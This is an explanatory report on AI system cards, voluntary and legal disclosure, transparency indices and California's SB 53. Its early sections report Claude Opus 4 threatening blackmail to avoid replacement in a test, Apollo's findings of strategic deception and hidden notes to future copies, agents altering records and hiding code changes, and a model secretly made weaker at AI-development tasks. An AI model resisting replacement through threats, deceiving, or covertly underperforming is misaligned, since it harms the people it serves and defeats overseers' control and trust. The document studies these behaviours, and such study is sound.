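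The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, but less often.

Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The researchers had therefore designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model behaved badly, it almost always described openly what it was doing. Anthropic saw no sign of the same tendency in ordinary use and did not think its concerns about the model's behaviour amounted to a major new risk.

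The company also called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". That describes what researchers saw across a much wider set of tests, whereas the 84% rate applies only to a scenario they built to produce the behaviour, so the two claims are compatible. A regulator cannot tell from either claim how often a model in use would encounter a similar situation. The passage on blackmail also omits the number of runs and the full text of the emails, so an outsider could build a similar test from it but could not repeat the original.

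Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model, was more alarmed. It found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the model fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

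Anthropic published this advice in the card. It attributed Apollo's results largely to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions, and said it had mostly fixed this through further training. That training included restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out. Readers can see that an outside tester objected and how the developer responded. But Apollo's results apply to a version that Anthropic did not release, and the evidence that the final model was better came mainly from Anthropic.

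### What readers kept and left out

News organisations kept the fictional company and the affair in their reports, but they handled the conditions of the test differently. Fortune (2025) opened by reporting that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", then explained that the company was fictional. Further down, it called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had no ethical options, but still said the test showed that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning. This is close to Anthropic's own account, although someone who read only the opening would have missed the lack of ethical options, which was the most important condition.

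Quartz reported that Anthropic had "admitted" that every version it tested could be made to act inappropriately to preserve itself. The quotation was accurate but left out the start of Anthropic's sentence, which limited the claim to extreme situations and to prompts that encourage strategic reasoning. The word "admitted" also made a result that the company had deliberately looked for sound like a confession. The Decoder correctly reported the 84% as a share of test runs, but its headline presented the blackmail of an engineer as a real event.

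Two outlets differed on how the blackmail related to ASL-3. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) said the rating was largely about nuclear and biological weapons and treated the blackmail as a separate worry. Notebookcheck accurately described the behaviour as rare in ordinary contexts and usually blatant, but wrongly claimed that the increase in its frequency "underscores why" Anthropic had released the model under ASL-3. A legislator's aide who relied on Notebookcheck could have concluded that companies tighten their safeguards when a model tries to blackmail someone, although Anthropic had tied this decision to weapons.

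Researchers and specialist writers were more interested in whether other models did the same. *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, from IBTimes UK, reports that the Anthropic safety researcher Aengus Lynch wrote on X that "It's not just Claude", and that leading models from several developers behaved similarly whatever their goals. This made the finding less embarrassing for Anthropic but more serious for everyone else. Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly writes about system cards, described the test in his long review *Claude 4 You* as a carefully constructed scenario that left the model no other options, but he still considered the result a warning sign. Willison quoted the blackmail passage and called the card "so much fun".

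Engineers, journalists and bloggers could all discuss this finding because it consisted of a short story and a number. People could easily repeat the story without its conditions, just as they could use Ferrier's drawing of the brain without knowing that it was based on a monkey's. The card did include those conditions, so anyone who doubted a headline could look them up.

### What Anthropic changed

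The best-documented change followed inside Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the problems with Claude 4, including blackmail, made it clear that the company had to improve its safety training. They considered three possible causes: safety training that accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, a harmful side effect of other training, and safety training that failed to cover such situations.

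They now think a gap in the safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the blackmail test the model worked as an agent and could take actions such as sending emails. They suggest that, without suitable training, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on the text it had learned from earlier. Two results support this explanation. A Claude model behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, and further training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehaviour.

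This gives some support to people who dismissed the test as fiction, since the model seems to have been following a plot. But an agent in a real company could treat ordinary emails as the start of a drama too, which would be just as bad for the engineer. To dismiss the finding, a sceptic would have to show that the model can reliably distinguish fiction from real work, or that it behaves better when it treats the situation as real.

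Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the test. They measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples.

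These experiments also show how a good result in a system card can mislead. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

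*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public post, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the company's later set of blackmail scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail up to 96% of the time. This is weak evidence about Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on similar material. The results for later models are more informative because Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios, although their training data may have included accounts of the test, which was famous by then. In a follow-up study of other simulated workplaces, Anthropic found agents that altered records, hid a change to computer code and mislabelled a transcript. Good results on the blackmail scenarios therefore don't show that the wider problem has gone away.

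Press coverage of the explanation left out some detail, as coverage of the finding had. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) emphasised science fiction, while Kutasov and colleagues had mainly blamed a gap in Anthropic's own training. Part of this simplification came from Anthropic, which had publicly attributed the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

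### A passage that outsiders got changed

A passage in the card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had a much faster effect. In it, Anthropic disclosed a new restriction on requests for help with developing advanced language models. The model would become less effective at such work, and users would not be able to tell. Anthropic said it did this because recent models had become able to speed up their own development.

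Jonathon Ready, a reader of the card, drew attention to the passage, and Willison linked to his post the next day. Many AI researchers use Claude, so a hidden restriction could have spoiled their results. After an outcry, Anthropic told Wired that it would make the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison recorded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists the revision in its changelog for 11 June, two days after the release.

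Anthropic had described its own policy, so anyone could object to it without running an experiment or obtaining secret evidence. The people affected also had influence as customers with a public audience. By contrast, readers who doubted the 84% would have needed a way to test the model, and those who accepted it had no particular decision to ask the company to reverse. However, Anthropic got into trouble because it had disclosed the restriction, and a company that wanted to avoid an outcry could have left the passage out.

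### The card for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users in biology and cybersecurity. Customers who started with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) read about coding, reasoning and scientific work before safety. The system card assesses catastrophic risks near the beginning and includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute and from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

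Mowshowitz (2026) published a review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, two days after the release. He thought Anthropic's decisions were usually good but called how it reached them "a function of vibes". The company collects a lot of data, finds that the new model is somewhat better than the old one, and then judges whether it has crossed a threshold.

One of his examples was a research exercise with Mythos 5.2. Participants worked on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often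 overestimated how original its ideas were.

These results can support different conclusions. The time saved had nearly doubled, but the plans were still poor. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but he wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Without that information, an outsider can check the figures but cannot tell whether Anthropic followed its own rule.

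Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a different threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. He argued that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

METR had been examining this question for months. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how little detail they asked for, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration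 in research. METR noted that the report depended heavily on non-public evidence, some of which it had seen through other work with Anthropic.

By November, readers could compare the company's judgement with an outside estimate. The disagreement was less clear-cut than the one over n3, because 1.9 and "below the threshold" are not answers to the same calculation. To settle it, Anthropic would have to specify how much acceleration crosses the threshold and how to measure it.

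### What an outsider can check

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They proposed it because existing reports often gave third parties too little information to judge the quality of the tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing, and outsiders can use it to assess a finished report.

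*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from the spring of 2025. Developers had published them before STREAM existed, so the comparison describes ordinary practice rather than compliance. The paper also notes that several developers already share many details privately with organisations such as national AI safety institutes. Public reporting lets other experts find mistakes and suggest better methods.

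STREAM would help with the kind of details missing from the blackmail passage, but its current version does not cover tests like the one described there. A reporting standard also cannot guarantee that a test measures the right thing. If a developer described a weak biology quiz in full detail, readers would know that the quiz was weak, which is useful, but they still would not know how dangerous the model was.

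Thresholds are most useful when the developer sets them before seeing the results. Readers can then check whether the company applied stronger safeguards at the score it named, whereas a company that sets the threshold afterwards can use almost any result to justify release. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 was easier to follow than many because its policy also covered uncertainty. The company could not show that the model was below the threshold for weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards. Critics could dispute that decision without first proving that the model was dangerous.

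Outside testers add a second source of evidence, especially when they write their own conclusions. Apollo's advice is the best example, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to want it in the card. Still, the developer usually decides whom to invite, which version they test and how long they have. It also matters whether that version is the one people will use. Samadi credits OpenAI for warning in its o1 card that it had tested a nearly final version of the model, and that other ways of prompting the model might reveal greater abilities.

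Samadi considers a release document strong when an outsider can follow it from a test result to a threshold, then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision. More pages don't necessarily help, because a reader can get lost in 319 pages or be reassured simply by the length.

### Whether cards will become less informative

Some observers expect system cards to get worse as AI becomes more capable. If the risks rise, a company that wants to describe its model as safe will have to leave out more or argue less honestly. Governments may also become more willing to intervene, which would make a frank account riskier for the company. Companies will want to protect valuable research methods from rivals, so more of the evidence will be private. They may also use AI to draft their cards, and for a time busy staff may accept drafts that aren't yet good enough.

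Developers' more respectable reason to withhold details is also that models learn from published tests. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the character of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included transcripts from the company's earlier research on deception. Publishing a test makes it easier to check, but the test may soon stop working. Developers could avoid some of this problem by giving the full test to outside testers under confidentiality, but the public would then have to trust the testers.

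The decline is a forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. METR's review confirms that an important safety argument already depended on private evidence. But six months after that critical review, Anthropic still included METR's results in the card for Claude Fable 5.2. More capable AI could also help outsiders, for instance by checking long transcripts and repeating experiments. As the stakes rise, more people will have reason to read the cards closely.

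Even a poor system card gives critics statements to quote, which they would not have if the company published nothing. Ready could object to the hidden restriction because Anthropic had written it down, and METR could criticise the staff survey because Anthropic had based an argument on it.

This creates a problem for anyone who wants to punish bad disclosure. In a comment that Mowshowitz collected after the Claude 4 release, David Manheim imagined only one car company publishing how many people its cars killed or injured. That company would look "monstrously unsafe" next to its competitors but would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number. If journalists and regulators are harder on a company with a flawed card than on one with no card, companies will learn not to publish cards. Withholding them was already possible in May 2025, when Fortune observed that Anthropic, unlike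 some other leading developers, had released its new models together with a full safety report.

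## Late and missing documents: what outsiders can do with voluntary disclosure

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card or any other report on its safety tests. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had promised several governments that it would publish safety information about such models. The promises were voluntary, so critics could accuse Google of breaking them but could not force it to publish the information.

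### Twenty-two days without a card

On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the report still had not appeared. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had said there was no card because the release was "experimental". Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, pointed out that without a card nobody outside the company could know whether Google had run any safety tests.

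Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was only a few pages long and left the results on dangerous capabilities for later reports, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager". He noted that it lacked, for example, the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations he considered possible. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the model reached all users. The first would be much more worrying, but nobody could tell from the card which was right.

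On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous advances in areas such as hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

### The promises that critics quoted

Critics relied on three sets of commitments that Google had accepted:

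| Commitment | What Google agreed to make public |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Reports on major releases more powerful than the current state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial tests |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | How the company assesses risks, and how outsiders such as governments take part, if they do |

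The White House text let companies withhold dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish, and the Seoul text exempted information that was risky or commercially sensitive. None of the passages critics quoted set a deadline. Google could therefore say it was keeping its promises, as long as it treated the March version as an experiment that came before the real release.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, is careful about this distinction. It accuses Google of violating only the spirit of its commitment to assess risks before deployment. It does accuse Google of explicitly violating its commitment to explain whether governments take part in testing, because Google had not answered reporters who asked about this directly.

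On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable;
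- name the government agencies and other outside testers involved in each release, and say when they did the testing.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The parliamentarians could not measure how dangerous Gemini was, but they knew that a document should exist. They could count the days until it appeared and compare its contents with Google's promises. Outsiders can easily notice that a standard document is missing, even if they would not have understood all of it.

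This kind of complaint doesn't necessarily target the worst offender. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published none for Grok 4, which it released in July.

### What the complaint achieved

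The documents Google published in April are weak evidence that criticism works. Google had already said on 2 April that a report was coming, and it said in the first card that more would follow. Public pressure may have led Google to publish them sooner, but it might have published them on the same dates anyway.

The clearest result came when TIME asked Google who had tested the model. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had given the model to the AI Security Institute only after the release on 25 March. This made its general statement about government testing much less reassuring. The late access did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", but it was unflattering, and Google's own documents had left it out.

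In its replies to Fortune and TIME, Google did not agree to any of the letter's three requests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists cards for many later models, some dated as recently as August 2026. These dates are for the latest updates, so they don't show how long users waited for the first versions or whether the letter had any influence.

### How an index turns documents into scores

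A dispute about one company cannot show whether its competitors are any better. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compared 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power.
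- 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it.
- 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

One indicator, for example, is whether the developer has disclosed the size of its training data. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report addressing every indicator. The researchers used public sources to write reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Two team members then scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

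The final average was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Several companies declined to take part. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

The index separates what companies publish from what outsiders can check. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four published risk evaluations at the time of release, and only IBM made its evaluations repeatable. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions whose answers were in that data.

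A developer can earn a point without telling the public much. Under the 2025 rules, it can say that it doesn't have the information and name the company that does, which is more helpful than silence but isn't the same as publishing the information. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, received full marks for usage data. Yet Wan and colleagues report that Writer, like IBM, lacks information about how intensively its customers use its models, so it probably earned some of those marks by saying that it didn't know.

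### Why the average fell

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the 2025 result looks like a sharp drop. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the project, titled its announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year".

But the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new ones, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. For instance, a developer could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

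The group of companies had changed too. Four of the 13 were new to the index and averaged only 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of about six points, roughly a third of the overall drop of 17. That six-point drop reflects stricter questions as well as any real loss of openness. Changes also varied widely between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

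For a fairer comparison, Wan and colleagues looked at how the same companies had answered the nine unchanged indicators. They give examples of what changed rather than a combined score:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing on the size of its data |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | Nothing on its supplier |
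| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and hours of use, but not the number of chips |

Anyone can confirm that these losses are real by comparing the two answers. They support the claim that some companies have become more secretive, but we can't tell from them how much of the 17-point fall comes from secrecy.

### A second scorer with different values

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how safely they behave, and transparency is only one part of the assessment. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The July 2026 edition gave no company more than a C+.

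Eight companies appear in both indexes:

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.01) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) |
| xAI | 14 | F (0.65) |

The two scorers broadly agree on which companies rank highest and lowest, even though they worked at different times and asked different questions. They disagree most about the Chinese company DeepSeek. It earned transparency points for releasing its model for anyone to download and describing the computing behind it, but it failed the safety index, where reviewers found no published safety framework and little risk assessment to grade.

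Some of the safety index's indicators also reflect the institute's own views about AI policy. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. A company could be entirely open about its models and still disagree with that proposal. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much this one affected the result.

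The institute also admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its grades therefore organise the available evidence and add expert judgement, but they can't replace an inspection.

### The case for symbolic compliance

Sceptics could accept that these scores are useful but doubt that the documents behind them change anything. The lawyers and civil society analysts interviewed for the Microsoft study had similar doubts about companies' motives. Social scientists studied this problem in other fields long before model cards existed.

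In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American civil rights law prohibited discrimination but left employers considerable freedom to decide what compliance looked like. Many set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which showed that they were paying attention to the law whether or not they changed whom they hired. Her book *Working Law* (2016) argues that judges came to accept these offices and policies as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped decide what the law required of them.

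Something similar happened with the voluntary commitments on AI. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", which affected when it thought it owed the public a report. OpenAI said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". This had some basis, since OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose risks it had assessed publicly. When a company's promise leaves its main terms undefined, the company can usually find a reasonable-sounding definition under which it has kept the promise.

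Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), his study of the rapid spread of auditing in Britain. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems rather than its work. Organisations then learn to make themselves easy to audit, and the audit can become a ritual that reassures people without telling them much about the quality of the work.

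IBM's near-perfect score could be an example. The researchers had sent companies sample answers and noticed that almost every IBM disclosure copied their format. But IBM included information that most of its competitors kept secret. For instance, it estimated the cost of its Granite model at $10 million and broke the figure down into data processing, experiments and training. That is more than a ritual, although it may have been easier for IBM than for others. IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about the models they buy, while a company racing to build the most powerful model might lose more by revealing its methods.

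In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford question whether making a system visible is enough to hold anyone accountable for it. Among the ten limits of transparency they list, one is that information achieves little when the people who receive it have no power to act, and repeated exposure without consequences may only make them cynical. Another is that a large volume of disclosed material can hide what matters. They also note that a disclosure may come too late to be useful. Gemini's first card had this problem, because Google published it when millions of people could already use the model.

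Disclosure is more likely to be useful when it is written for a particular reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first ask who will read a document and what decision it might inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They discuss Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, one of which described a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments, security teams and other AI developers can use such cases to look for similar threats, whereas the parliamentarians who read Gemini's model card could do little with it beyond complaining.

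### Evidence that scoring changes what companies publish

The 2024 edition of the transparency index provides the best evidence against the sceptics. The researchers had previously relied on what companies published, but that year they asked companies to fill in reports, and 14 did. These companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha each got about half of their points from new disclosures. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

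There was no comparison group of companies that the researchers did not contact, and the figures come from the people who run the index. But the link between the requests and the disclosures is unusually direct. The researchers asked for specific information, and it appeared in documents that companies had written for them. It's unlikely that all of it would have become public at the same time anyway. Some of the new information was minor, such as a statement that a company had not used human labour to create its training data.

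A second example is the commitment many American companies made to the White House to protect their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it. Earlier research found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the commitments had published nothing about protecting weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures made for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect.

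The safety index has obtained information in the same way. Five of its nine companies answered a survey, and the institute published their responses. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers criticised the practice but still gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment.

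Some of these gains did not last. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the transparency index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

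The evidence that scores make companies behave more safely is much weaker. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, while Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The indicators and the panel changed somewhat in between, so small differences mean little. Over a similar period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

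Edelman's work gives one reason not to dismiss even symbolic measures. She observed that an equal opportunity office can create a group of people inside the organisation who want the office to succeed. Some companies set up internal procedures to answer the transparency index, and the employees who run them may argue for openness when nobody outside is watching. But a company can close such an office or stop responding to the index. Bankston concluded in April 2025 that if developers kept failing to honour their commitments, lawmakers would have to write requirements that they "can't shirk". California and the European Union have since begun to enforce reporting rules.

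## Documents required by law: California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the deadline that Google's voluntary promises lacked. Since January 2026, developers of the largest AI models have had to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. The legislature wrote in the law that it acted because some companies' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

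Calling a release "experimental" would be a weaker excuse under this law, because a developer deploys a model whenever it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could have argued that its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a test, but it would have had to explain why testing required making the model available to hundreds of millions of users.

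The European Union (EU) also requires documents under its AI Act, which divides the information among regulators, companies that build products on a model, and the public.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

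| Document | Who writes it | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | How the company sets capability thresholds, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents | The public |
| Transparency report, basic part | All frontier developers | Website, contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The public |
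| Transparency report, risk part | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

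A developer can put the contents of a transparency report in a system card or model card, so companies that already published such cards could keep their formats.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The face recognition errors that inspired model cards fall outside this definition, so a transparency report can satisfy the law without mentioning them.

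Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and must then follow it. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The law lists the subjects a framework must address but doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by setting lenient thresholds and keeping to them.

Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

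Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing.

### The first alleged violation

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework, which requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

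OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for high-risk models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

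The Midas Project could make its case because the law links two public documents that anyone can compare. The framework describes what OpenAI will do, and the report on the model describes what it did. But the two sides disagreed about what a sentence meant, and they had nothing like the computer program that the Norwegian mathematicians could correct. Even a reader who accepted OpenAI's interpretation would have to trust its judgement of the model. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

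The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. That is normal for a law enforcement agency, but it left readers without an official answer about what the framework required or whether OpenAI had complied.

OpenAI was exposed to this complaint because it had promised something fairly specific. A company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" would be harder to accuse, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 already requires very little of companies: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

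### Trust before verification

SB 53's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for advice, and they recommended that the state "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, examines how to put this into practice a year after SB 53 passed. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say. The resulting evidence should also help legislators decide when to regulate, since acting too early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

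In its first year, the law did more to build trust than to enable verification. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Two of the study's writers have since taken jobs connected to the law, Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic.

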